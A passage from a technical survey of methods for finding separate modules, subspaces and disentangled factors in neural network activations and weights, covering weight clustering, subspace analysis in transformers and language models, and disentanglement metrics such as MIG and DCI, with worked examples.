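$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all connections attached to the group's units. A lower n-cut means better separation. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group.

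Weights can reveal the mixed unit when correlations do not. Suppose each unit in our example layers has a connection of strength 1 to every factor it depends on. In the duplicate layer, the graph has two disconnected parts, one for each factor, so the n-cut is zero. In the XOR layer, $h_3$ connects to both shape and colour, so any split must cut at least one connection. The split with the lowest n-cut separates shape and $h_1$ from everything else, and its n-cut is $\tfrac13+\tfrac15$, or about 0.53.

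In real networks, Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering to search for a good partition. They compute $k$ eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the connections, use them to give each unit a position in $k$-dimensional space, and group units that lie close together. Most of their experiments use 12 groups. To check that a low n-cut isn't simply due to the network having a few large weights and many small ones, they shuffle the weights within each layer 50 times and cluster each shuffled network the same way.

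The following results are for networks that the researchers pruned by gradually removing 90% of the weights near the end of training. Each cell gives, in order, the average n-cut of five trained networks, the average n-cut of their shuffled versions, and how many of the five beat all 50 of their own shuffles. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles.

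| Pruned network and images | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 8.88, 9.18 (5 of 5) | 8.35, 9.25 (5 of 5) |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 8.69, 9.03 (5 of 5) | 8.11, 9.13 (5 of 5) |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.46, 10.03 (0 of 5) | 10.27, 10.07 (0 of 5) |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 10.38, 10.06 (0 of 5) | 9.97, 9.95 (0 of 5) |
| Larger convolutional (VGG), CIFAR-10 | 8.13, 3.60 (0 of 5) | 6.34, 7.98 (5 of 5) |

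The fully connected networks were consistently more clusterable than their shuffles, but the convolutional ones mostly were not. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), now marked as superseded, also tested fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. With four groups, only one of ten networks trained without dropout was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffles, compared with nine of ten trained with dropout. Lange and colleagues suggest that the near copies they found may explain why dropout also makes weights more clusterable.

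Even in the positive results, the divisions are weak. In the MNIST networks trained without dropout, about 74% of a typical group's connection strength left the group, compared with 77% after shuffling. Filan and colleagues also tested six well-known networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. All six were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but ResNet-50's n-cut was 4.13, compared with 4.19 after shuffling. A difference that small can be statistically clear but of little use to someone who wants to study one group at a time.

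The choice of $k$, the number of groups, also matters. Results for fully connected networks were similar with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but with two groups, none of 40 networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST was more clusterable than all of its shuffles. The method would therefore have found no convincing split into two groups in networks that it rated as clusterable with 12.

Some evidence suggests that the clusters reflect separate computations. Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side in each image and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, which lets a network process the two halves separately before combining them. After pruning, all five networks were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, with an average n-cut of 8.46 against 9.18. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, three of five were more clusterable, and the averages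 were 8.92 and 9.04. The tests did not check whether any cluster handled a particular half.

Another of their experiments shows why such a check is necessary. They trained ten networks without dropout to memorise random labels for 3,000 random-pixel images. All ten were more clusterable than their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.75, close to that of the MNIST networks, even though the images had no shapes, colours or other meaningful factors for the clusters to represent. Networks that failed to learn the labels for a larger set of random images showed no such clustering. Clusterable weights may therefore indicate that a network has learned something, but they do not show that it has separated factors.

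Clustering by weights requires no input data, so it avoids the problem of correlated factors in the inputs used for measurement. The shuffled networks also provide a clear baseline. But as Lange and colleagues note, earlier experiments found that even extremely sparse connections between modules do not guarantee that the modules do different things. Rescaling a ReLU unit can also change the n-cut, even though the unit's scale is arbitrary. The evidence from 2021 covers only image classifiers.

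### Pruning before clustering

Weight clustering is hard to evaluate on ordinary tasks because nobody knows the correct grouping of units. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) avoid this problem in *Neural Sculpting* by building tasks from known sub-functions. In one task, two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the other two outputs depend only on the last two. After ordinary training, networks with two or three hidden layers solved this task perfectly, but their weights did not show the division, since the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were not reliably weaker than the paths between related ones.

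Patil and colleagues therefore prune the network before clustering it. They repeatedly remove the units that matter least to the loss and retrain, for as long as the network regains its original accuracy. Then they do the same with individual connections. In our duplicate layer, the first step would probably remove one unit from each pair of copies. That would eliminate the duplicates $Q$ relies on, but their clustering doesn't need them.

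For each remaining unit, they list the units in later layers that it can reach through the surviving connections. They then group units in the same layer that have similar lists. They choose the number of groups using a distance-based version of $Q$, where lower values are better. This score cannot be used to decide whether a layer should be a single group or whether every unit should be its own group, so they add a unit separability test for those cases.

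The test compares how many later units two units both reach with the number expected by chance. If there are $g$ later units, and units $i$ and $j$ reach $o_i$ and $o_j$ of them, the expected overlap is

$$\mathbb E[o_{ij}]=\frac{o_i\,o_j}{g} .$$

Two units that each reach 5 of 10 later units would share 2.5 on average by chance. They count as separable if they share only one, but not if they share four. The method uses this test to decide whether to separate the units when the best partition leaves just two together, and whether to merge the groups when the best partition has two. Finally, the method joins groups in neighbouring layers if most of their connections run between them.

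The most convincing result comes from networks that classify two MNIST digits at once. Each network received two images side by side and had ten outputs per image. Patil and colleagues trained 36 networks of various widths and depths, and their method recovered two completely separate modules in 33 of them.

In a harder task, networks computed three logical functions of two digits, each from 0 to 7. The method usually found the modules for the three outputs, but it found separate modules for the two digits only in the deeper networks. It often put units in the middle layers into a single module. In experiments with simpler logical functions, the method did worse as the sub-functions shared more of their inputs or fed fewer outputs.

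Testing against known answers makes this better evidence than a high $Q$ or a low n-cut alone. But the method finds groups in a network it has pruned and retrained, and the original network may have solved the task differently. The method is therefore better suited to finding the structure of a task than to describing a finished network. The user must also set thresholds. Patil and colleagues required 90% of connections to run between two groups before joining them in the logical tasks, but only 60% in the digit tasks.

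### Clustering by task variance

When a network performs many tasks, the tasks can help sort its units. Neuroscientists introduced a method for this in 2019, using recurrent networks, which carry their activations forward from one moment to the next. For each unit and each task, they computed the task variance, which is how much the unit's activity varies across the stimuli in that task. They then divided each unit's task variances by the largest of them, which gave the unit a profile of values between 0 and 1, and grouped units with similar profiles.

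The method can group units that respond to different stimuli if they are active in the same tasks. For example, it can group a unit that responds to upward motion with one that responds to downward motion. This makes it useful for finding units with a shared role, though that role may not correspond to a factor.

The idea can also be adapted to factors if an investigator can vary one while holding the other fixed. In the duplicate layer, the shape units would have the profile (1, 0), because they vary with shape but not colour, and the colour units would have (0, 1). In the XOR layer, $h_3$ varies when either factor changes, so its profile is (1, 1), which shows that it is mixed. The method succeeds here, where correlation fails, because it uses information about which factor is changing, but this requires someone to know the factors already.

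The number of groups still depends on the clustering procedure. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies the method to networks trained on five tasks and uses the silhouette score to choose a number of groups from 2 to 20. In every network, this produced a group of units active in all the tasks and other groups that specialised in one or two. Because the search starts at two groups, it cannot show that the units form only one.

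The 2019 experiments found many clusters in most networks with nonnegative units, but very few in networks with tanh units, whose activations run from −1 to 1. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) revised that conclusion in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They trained networks on 15 tasks, divided each task into periods, such as seeing a stimulus, remembering it and responding, and computed each unit's variance in each period. In networks with nonnegative units, distinct groups of units were active in periods that required similar computations, and switching off a group could impair only the tasks that relied on it.

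Tanh networks had no such clear groups of units. But when Driscoll and colleagues compared the periods instead of the units, similar computations had similar variance profiles, much as in the other networks. They concluded that the clusters were present but did not line up with single units, so the original method could not identify them. As with the rotated layer, grouping units will miss the separation in these networks, which we would expect from Whittington and colleagues' results on nonnegative activations.

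## Finding subspaces when single units mix factors

If a layer's structure doesn't align with single units, as in Driscoll and colleagues' tanh networks, an investigator can divide the layer's directions instead of its units. A partition of directions consists of an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects activation space, and a list of dimensions $d_1,\dots,d_S$ that add up to the number of units. The first $d_1$ coordinates of $Rh$ form one subspace, the next $d_2$ form another, and so on. If $R$ leaves the axes unchanged, this is an ordinary partition of units. In the layer whose units blend shape and colour at 45 degrees, the right $R$ undoes that rotation, and the list $(1,1)$ then gives each factor its own subspace.

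The drawback of allowing rotations is a much larger search. Four units can be split into two groups in only seven ways, but four-dimensional space has infinitely many rotations. An investigator therefore needs either control over the factors or an objective that a computer can optimise.

### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues controlled the factors because they generated the data themselves. They ran five small random processes side by side. At each step, three processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each of the $3^3\times4^2=432$ possible combinations was a single token with its own number, and a transformer learned to predict the next token in the sequence. Nothing in the numbers indicated that each token stood for five symbols.

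To predict well, the network has to track what the tokens so far imply about the hidden state of each of the five processes. The belief about one process takes three numbers, which are the probabilities of three hidden states in the processes with three symbols. The numbers must satisfy one constraint, such as adding up to 1, so they vary in two dimensions. A factored representation stores the five beliefs separately and needs $5\times2=10$ dimensions. A joint representation has one number for every combination of states, again with one constraint, so it needs $3^5-1=242$.

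The factored form is sufficient when beliefs about the processes are independent, as a smaller example shows. Suppose there are two processes with two hidden states each, and the first is in state A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6. If the beliefs are independent, the four combinations have probabilities 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08, which can be calculated from the original two numbers. But if the processes are certain to be in matching states, with probabilities 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, each process has a 0.5 probability of being in state A. The same is true if all four combinations have probability 0.25, so a factored representation cannot distinguish these two situations.

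Shai and colleagues recorded the activations after the last layer and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. They then counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variance. A factored representation still needs 10 directions, but a joint one needs only 135, because the activations barely vary along many of its 242 dimensions. The trained network needed about 11, down from about 100 before training.

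The network in the main experiment had only 120-dimensional activations, so it could not have held a full joint representation. Networks with up to 480 dimensions provide stronger evidence, because they had ample room for a joint representation and still learned a nearly factored one.

The researchers also used linear regression to recover the belief about each process from the activations. This alone does not establish separation, because the probabilities for one process are sums of entries in the joint table, so the same regression would succeed on a joint representation.

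### The vary-one procedure

To find the subspace for each factor, Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time. They held the symbols of the other four processes fixed, ran the network on many sequences for the remaining process, and subtracted the average activation. They repeated this for many settings of the fixed processes, pooled the centred activations and applied PCA. The leading directions span the candidate subspace for the process that varied.

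In the rotated layer, where shape $s$ and colour $c$ are coin tosses of ±1, fixing $c=+1$ and varying $s$ gives the activations $(\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,-\sqrt2)$. Subtracting their average leaves $\pm(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Fixing $c=-1$ leaves the same two points, so shape varies along a single direction, $(1,1)$. Fixing the shape and varying the colour gives the perpendicular direction, $(1,-1)$.

Shai and colleagues compared the resulting subspaces in two ways. The first is to count dimensions. For subspaces $A$ and $B$,

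$$\dim(A+B)=\dim A+\dim B-\dim(A\cap B),$$

where $A+B$ contains every sum of a vector from $A$ and a vector from $B$. If the separate dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the pooled data, which Shai and colleagues call the union, the subspaces share directions.

The second is an overlap score. Let the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. Then

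$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{1}{\min(d_A,d_B)}\left\lVert Q_A^{\top}Q_B\right\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the larger one contains the smaller. For two lines, it is the squared cosine of the angle between them. The example layers give these results:

| Layer | Shape dimensions | Colour dimensions | Sum | Union | Overlap |
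|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rotated | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| XOR | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |

In the XOR layer, both measures detect the direction of $h_3$, which the two factors share and which correlations between units missed.

Counting dimensions is a weaker test than measuring overlap. The dimensions of two subspaces add up whenever the subspaces have no direction in common, so additivity doesn't show that they are perpendicular, although Shai and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. For example, two lines 30 degrees apart have dimensions that sum to 2, and together they span 2 dimensions, but their overlap is 0.75.

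In the trained transformer, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned only 12, so they were nearly but not exactly separate. Both numbers exceed the predicted 10, at least partly because the activations for the two processes with four symbols spread over more than two dimensions. One possible reason is that the network also stored the symbols themselves. Distinguishing four symbols symmetrically takes three dimensions and distinguishing three takes two, so the five processes would need $2\times3+3\times2=12$. The table that turns tokens into the network's first activations did have about 12 substantial dimensions, and it already separated the five sets of symbols.

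The overlap scores fell during training for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the first two directions of each subspace. Those two directions contained most of the predicted geometry of the beliefs. A low overlap can arise by chance in a wide layer, since two random planes in 120 dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/120, or about 0.02. The researchers therefore compared the scores with those of untrained networks, where the subspaces overlapped substantially.

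Perpendicular subspaces can still share information. In the altered duplicate layer, where shape and colour agree nine times in ten, the shape and colour directions have an overlap of 0 but share 0.53 bits. Shai and colleagues tested a related case by arranging the processes in a chain, so that symbols from earlier processes affected how later ones changed. The beliefs still factor, because everything that passes between the processes can be read from the tokens. The network again needed about 10 dimensions.

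The vary-one procedure is unsuitable for a chain because changing an early process also changes the later ones. For such cases, Shai and colleagues propose taking the regression from activations to beliefs and treating the directions it uses for each process as that process's subspace.

### When a factored representation loses information

A network might use the factored form only because that form loses no information. To test this, Shai and colleagues gave each token a probability $\varepsilon$ of being replaced by a random one. A genuine token carries evidence about all five processes, while a random one carries none. An observer cannot tell which kind it has seen, so its beliefs about the different processes become correlated. A factored representation discards these correlations and predicts less accurately.

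The experiments used values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.5. In every case, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed close to that with $\varepsilon$ up to 0.05, but with more noise they later expanded as the network improved its predictions. A network's apparent degree of separation can therefore depend on how long it has trained.

Shai and colleagues interpret the early shrinkage as a bias towards factored representations. This is plausible, but the evidence for the noisy runs is only a count of dimensions, without the overlap scores that support the noise-free result. In the noise-free run, the activations briefly occupied fewer dimensions than a factored representation needs, so a small count early in training does not show that the factors are separate.

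Recurrent networks only partly reproduced the findings. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance, but one with 64 units needed about 16. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory, spread their variance across dimensions in a similarly gradual way at 32 units. Linear regression could recover the five beliefs from all the networks. A simple recurrent network with 256 units had room for the joint representation but stayed much closer to the factored one.

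*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to two agents that respond to each other's outputs and finds separable linear representations of their beliefs in transformers trained on such data. Neither study establishes that large language models do the same with ordinary text. Shai and colleagues' transformers had at most four layers, and most of their training sequences were eight tokens long, although sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results. The researchers also used their knowledge of the factors to find the subspaces. Someone studying a language model usually doesn't have a list of its factors and cannot hold all but one fixed.

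### Independent subspace analysis

Independent subspace analysis, a long-standing method from signal processing, finds subspaces without being given the factors. It extends independent component analysis by allowing dependence within groups of directions and requiring independence only between groups. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a party where groups of people discuss different topics, so that voices depend on each other within a conversation but not across conversations.

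*Multiple Independent Subspace Clusterings* (2019) searches for a linear transformation that minimises the mutual information between pairs of subspaces. *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiography* (2021) describes running independent component analysis first, then using prior knowledge of the subspaces to regroup the components that belong together. Some algorithms, such as the one in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, do not require the size of each subspace in advance.

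The axes inside a recovered subspace have no special meaning. According to *Subspace Clustering in Wavelet Packets Domain* (2024), the method identifies subspaces only up to their order and any invertible linear transformation within each one. Pairwise criteria also miss the dependence in the XOR layer.

### Neighbour distance minimisation

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Many properties are mutually exclusive. For example, if the previous word is "the", it cannot also be "a". Superposition causes little interference among such features because they never occur together, while features that often coincide need perpendicular directions. Huang and Hahn therefore expect each group of mutually exclusive features to be superposed within its own subspace, and the subspaces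 of different groups to be perpendicular.

One experiment trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The features formed two groups of 20, and each group had one active feature 75% of the time and none otherwise. After training, features in different groups had perpendicular directions, while features in the same group had overlapping directions. The separation was weaker when each group had no active feature 75% of the time, because features from different groups were then rarely active together.

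To find such subspaces from activations alone, their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), rotates the space until each input has a close neighbour within every subspace. For $N$ activation vectors $h_n$ and a fixed list of dimensions, let $\hat h_n=Rh_n$, and let $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ be the coordinates of $\hat h_n$ in subspace $s$. NDM solves

$$\min_R\ \frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{dist}\left(\hat h_n^{(s)},\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\right)\qquad\text{with } R^{\top}R=I .$$

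Here $n^*$ is the input whose activation is closest to that of input $n$ within subspace $s$, so an input can have different neighbours in different subspaces. Most of the experiments use ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose the two factors in the rotated layer are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. With $N$ samples, the values along the correct axes cover a range of 2, and the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about $1/N$. Along the mixed units, the range is $2\sqrt2$ and the average distance is about $1.4/N$, so minimising this distance recovers the factors. If the factors are Gaussian with equal variance, every rotation gives the same average distance, so the method cannot identify the correct axes.

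The objective is also related to total correlation,

$$C=\sum_{s=1}^{S}H\big(\hat h^{(s)}\big)-H(\hat h).$$

Rotation does not change the joint entropy $H(\hat h)$, so reducing the entropies of the separate subspaces reduces $C$. Points with close neighbours tend to come from distributions with low entropy. The distance between neighbours tracks entropy only approximately, because the standard entropy estimate uses the logarithm of that distance. Huang and Hahn left out the logarithm after finding that it did not help.

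The method must also choose the number and size of the subspaces. It starts with many small subspaces of equal size and trains $R$. It then estimates the mutual information between each pair, divides it by the pair's combined number of dimensions, and merges pairs for which the result exceeds a threshold. It repeats training and merging until no pair is above the threshold. Because this step compares only pairs, it too would leave the XOR layer in three pieces if it started with single dimensions.

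In tests on four small networks with known feature groups, NDM found the correct number and size of subspaces in the two smaller ones. In the other two, with 160 and 400 features, it came close but sometimes got stuck with a subspace that mixed groups. The merging step generally worked well. In one network, normalised mutual information was 0.55 and 0.49 for the two pairs of subspaces that belonged together, and below 0.03 for all other pairs.

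### Tests on language models

Huang and Hahn had no list of true subspaces for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, so they relied on earlier research that had traced how the model identifies a person in a sentence and how it chooses a year later than a given one. In each of five tests, they changed one piece of information in the input, such as the previous token or the last two digits of the year. They then replaced the activations in one subspace at a time with those from the changed input and measured the effect on the output.

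If a partition is good, the effect should be concentrated in one subspace. Huang and Hahn measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one has nearly all the effect. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory. They also calculated it after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance, since a subspace can have a large effect merely because it is large.

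One comparison method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Clustering those directions gives another set of subspaces. The table shows the Gini coefficients averaged over the five tests.

| Partition | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
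| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| PCA (better of two versions) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Sparse autoencoder clusters | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

NDM's lead over the autoencoder clusters comes almost entirely from the adjusted measures, though the adjustments are reasonable. On raw effects the two are nearly equal, and the autoencoder clusters did better in two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn also chose NDM's settings based on how well those settings performed on these same tests, so the scores probably overstate how well the method would do on a new task.

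To interpret the subspaces, the researchers searched for inputs with similar activations in one subspace at a time. For one occurrence of the word "a", four subspaces of the same layer encoded the word itself, the word before it ("under"), its position in the text and the topic (permissions and licences). These subspaces usually encoded the same kinds of information for other inputs. Some small subspaces had no clear interpretation.

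They also tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, on prompts that contradicted what the models had learned, such as a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A model could complete a later sentence with "Literature", from the prompt, or "Physics", from its training. In Qwen, replacing the activations in one 256-dimensional subspace with those for an invented name made the model always choose the answer from the prompt. Disrupting the information from the prompt in that subspace had almost no effect. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, mattered mainly for the answer from the prompt. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 tests because nobody had mapped these mechanisms independently.

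In the language models, the search started with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, so it could not isolate a factor that occupies only two or three. The method also requires all subspaces to be perpendicular and uses the same partition for every input. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models activation space as a collection of regions, each with its own few directions of variation, instead of using a single global partition.

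### Deciding whether a subspace splits further

A method may return a subspace that still contains two factors. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define two ways in which a multi-dimensional feature can be reducible. In both, a rotation and shift split the feature's coordinates into two parts. The feature is separable if the parts are independent, as latitude and longitude might be. It is a mixture if it combines features that are never active together, at least one of which occupies fewer dimensions than the whole, such as a set of dog breeds that each have their own direction.

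Real features rarely meet these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information that any rotation can achieve:

$$S(f)=\min_R I(a;b).$$

A low index means the feature splits easily. The rotated layer with coin tosses has an index of 0, because a 45-degree turn makes its coordinates independent. In the XOR layer, the best split separates the direction $(1,1,1)$ from the plane perpendicular to it. These two parts still share 0.81 bits, so no rotation divides the layer into independent parts. A Gaussian feature always has an index of 0, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent.

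The mixture index measures how many points fit inside a thin band:

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\ P\left(\lvert v\cdot f+c\rvert<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(v\cdot f+c)^2\big]}\right).$$

The vector $v$ and the number $c$ set the band's direction and position, and $\epsilon$ sets its relative width. A high value suggests a mixture, because many inputs then lie in a space of fewer dimensions.

Days of the week are an example of a feature that should not split. They can be modeled as seven equally common points, evenly spaced around a circle. The lowest mutual information between perpendicular coordinates is 1.95 bits, which occurs when one axis passes through a day. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a band can contain at most two of the seven points, so the mixture index is 2/7, or 0.29. But if two features have their own axes and are each active half the time but never together, a band along one axis contains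 at least half the points.

Engels and colleagues applied the indices to GPT-2. They clustered the directions of a sparse autoencoder, reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time, and used PCA to project them onto planes. In each plane, they estimated the separability index by trying 1,000 angles and sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid. They estimated the mixture index by numerical search, then averaged each index over up to four planes.

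The researchers had already noticed circular arrangements of days, months and years by eye. Among 1,000 clusters ranked by $(1-M_\epsilon)\times S$, the clusters with these arrangements came 9th, 28th and 15th. When the researchers ranked the clusters separately on each index and scored each cluster by the smaller of its two rank numbers, they came 8th, 105th and 12th. The indices are therefore useful for choosing clusters to inspect, but the ranking depends on how they are combined. The indices also cover only two dimensions at a time, and there is no agreed cutoff for calling a feature irreducible.

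An irreducible plane need not represent a continuous quantity. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards the previous day, and "very late" towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this effect in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that gave a clock time and a day. The time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

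The model represented the time of day in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays. The main time-of-day direction made an angle of 88 degrees with that plane, and 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside it. Moving an activation part of the way towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it along the time-of-day direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

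## Scoring units against known factors

The methods so far propose groups of units, but we need labels to tell whether a group carries shape or colour. With synthetic pictures, an investigator knows the factors behind every input and can compare them with the units directly. Disentanglement metrics make this comparison, mostly one unit at a time. Their scores depend on different combinations of disentanglement in the narrow sense (at most one factor per unit), completeness (few units per factor) and explicitness (easy recovery of each factor).

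In the formulas below, the factors are $v_1,\dots,v_M$ and the units are $h_1,\dots,h_d$. The examples are the duplicate layer, the XOR layer and the rotated layer, whose two units blend shape and colour at 45 degrees.

### Holding one factor fixed

Two early metrics, BetaVAE and FactorVAE, share their names with the training methods they accompanied. Both test whether the units can be used to identify which factor was held fixed.

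For the BetaVAE metric, the investigator picks a factor at random and draws a batch of input pairs. The two inputs in each pair share the same value of that factor, and all other factors are random. The investigator takes the absolute difference in each unit's activation between the two inputs, then averages these differences over the batch. The averages from many such batches form a training set for a linear classifier that predicts the shared factor. The classifier's accuracy is the score. Guessing gives $1/M$, so some researchers rescale the score to start from zero.

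The FactorVAE metric uses batches of inputs in which one factor is held fixed. The investigator divides each unit's values by their standard deviation over the whole data set, then finds the unit that varies least in each batch. A majority vote links each unit to the factor that was most often fixed when that unit varied least. The score is again the accuracy, here of using these links to predict the fixed factor.

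Both metrics give the duplicate layer a perfect 1, so the copies don't lower its score. Fixing the shape makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ constant, and fixing the colour makes $h_3$ and $h_4$ constant. The XOR layer also gets 1, because $h_1$ is constant for a fixed shape and $h_2$ for a fixed colour. Its third unit varies in both cases, so it has no effect on the score.

These metrics are too generous to layers that mix factors. *Measuring Disentanglement* built layers of eight units in which each unit was a weighted sum of two of eight factors. Even with equal weights, the BetaVAE metric gave a perfect score, because each factor still had its own distinctive pair of less variable units. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, found similar failures. In one of their examples, three units each copied one of two factors, chosen at random for every input, and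 the BetaVAE score was 0.9967. In another, the units were these sums of three independent Gaussian factors:

$$0.5v_1+0.4v_2+0.5v_3,\qquad 0.4v_1+0.5v_2+0.5v_3,\qquad 0.4v_1+0.4v_2+0.6v_3 .$$

The FactorVAE score was 1, although every unit depended heavily on every factor. The metric is based only on which unit varies least when one factor is held fixed, so a slightly stronger dependence on one factor is enough for a perfect score.

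Both metrics can also score a layer too low. If a layer has perfectly disentangled units for two of ten factors and no information about the rest, the classifier recognises those two and guesses among the other eight, so its accuracy is 0.3. The score is low because it also depends on how many factors the layer represents.

### The gap between the two best units

The mutual information gap, or MIG, starts from each factor and asks whether one unit knows much more about it than any other:

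$$\text{MIG}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{I(v_i;h_{*})-I(v_i;h_{\circ})}{H(v_i)} .$$

For each factor, $h_*$ is the unit with the most mutual information and $h_\circ$ is the runner-up. Separated attribute predictability, or SAP, has the same form but replaces mutual information with a prediction score $S_{ij}$ for factor $i$ from unit $j$ alone:

$$\text{SAP}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(S_{i*}-S_{i\circ}\right).$$

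For continuous factors, $S_{ij}$ is the share of variance that a linear regression explains ($R^2$). For categorical factors, it is a classifier's accuracy.

The duplicate layer scores 0 on both MIG and SAP because the second-best unit for each factor scores as high as the best. A score of 0 correctly reflects the layer's lack of completeness, but it doesn't show whether the units mix factors. The gap between the top two units also can't show how many copies of each factor there are. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, layers with two copies of each factor and layers with four all had a MIG and SAP of 0.

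The XOR layer has a MIG of 1, because $h_3$ on its own shares no information with either factor. Its SAP is also 1 when computed with $R^2$. When computed with raw accuracy, its SAP is 0.5, the same as for a perfect layer with one unit per factor, because guessing a binary factor is already right half the time.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues judged five metrics by whether each gives high scores to all layers that have the property it is meant to reflect and low scores to all layers that lack it. They found that only MIG does both. For MIG, the property is that changing one factor changes only one unit. Their argument assumes that if only one unit carries information about a factor, then mainly that unit changes with it. The XOR layer is an exception, because swapping a square for a circle always changes both $h_1$ and $h_3$, yet MIG is 1.

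SAP fails both tests because it uses linear regression. Sepliarskaia and colleagues took factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 and set each unit to the 15th power of a different factor. Each unit still determines its factor exactly, but SAP is only 0.32. They then used three units, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_1^{25}+v_2^{25}$, and reported a SAP of 0.98, even though the third unit mixes both factors. The formula gives about 0.90, which is still far too high when every factor affects two units.

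Storing an angle as its sine and cosine causes a different error. *Measuring Disentanglement* found that layers that did this had a MIG of 0 and a SAP of 0.6. The MIG score is harsh but consistent with what MIG rewards. Over a full turn, only the sine correlates linearly with the angle, so SAP treats the sine unit as the only one that encodes it.

Some variants of MIG are meant to penalise mixing as well. For each unit, MIG-sup measures the gap between its two highest values of mutual information with the factors. JEMMIG adds the joint entropy of a factor and its best unit, which rises if that unit also varies with other factors. Both still compare one unit with one factor at a time, so they also miss $h_3$.

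### Profiles of importance

DCI reports separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To predict each factor from all the units, the investigator usually trains a random forest or a lasso (a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero). The importance $R_{ij}$ of unit $j$ for factor $i$ is the size of the unit's weight in a lasso, or how much splitting on the unit improves the predictions in a forest.

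The disentanglement of unit $j$ depends on how its importance is spread over factors:

$$D_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_{ij}\log_M p_{ij},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}} .$$

It is 1 if the unit matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all. The layer's score is an average of the $D_j$, weighted by each unit's share of the total importance. The completeness of factor $i$ uses the same formula in the other direction:

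$$C_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{d}q_{ij}\log_d q_{ij},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}} .$$

Informativeness is the predictor's accuracy. For factors scaled between 0 and 1, *Measuring Disentanglement* converts the mean squared error (MSE) into the score $1-6\,\text{MSE}$, because two unrelated variables spread evenly over that range have an average squared difference of 1/6.

In the duplicate layer, every unit matters for one factor, so disentanglement is 1. If the predictor splits the importance evenly between copies, completeness is

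$$1+2\left(\tfrac12\log_4\tfrac12\right)=0.5 .$$

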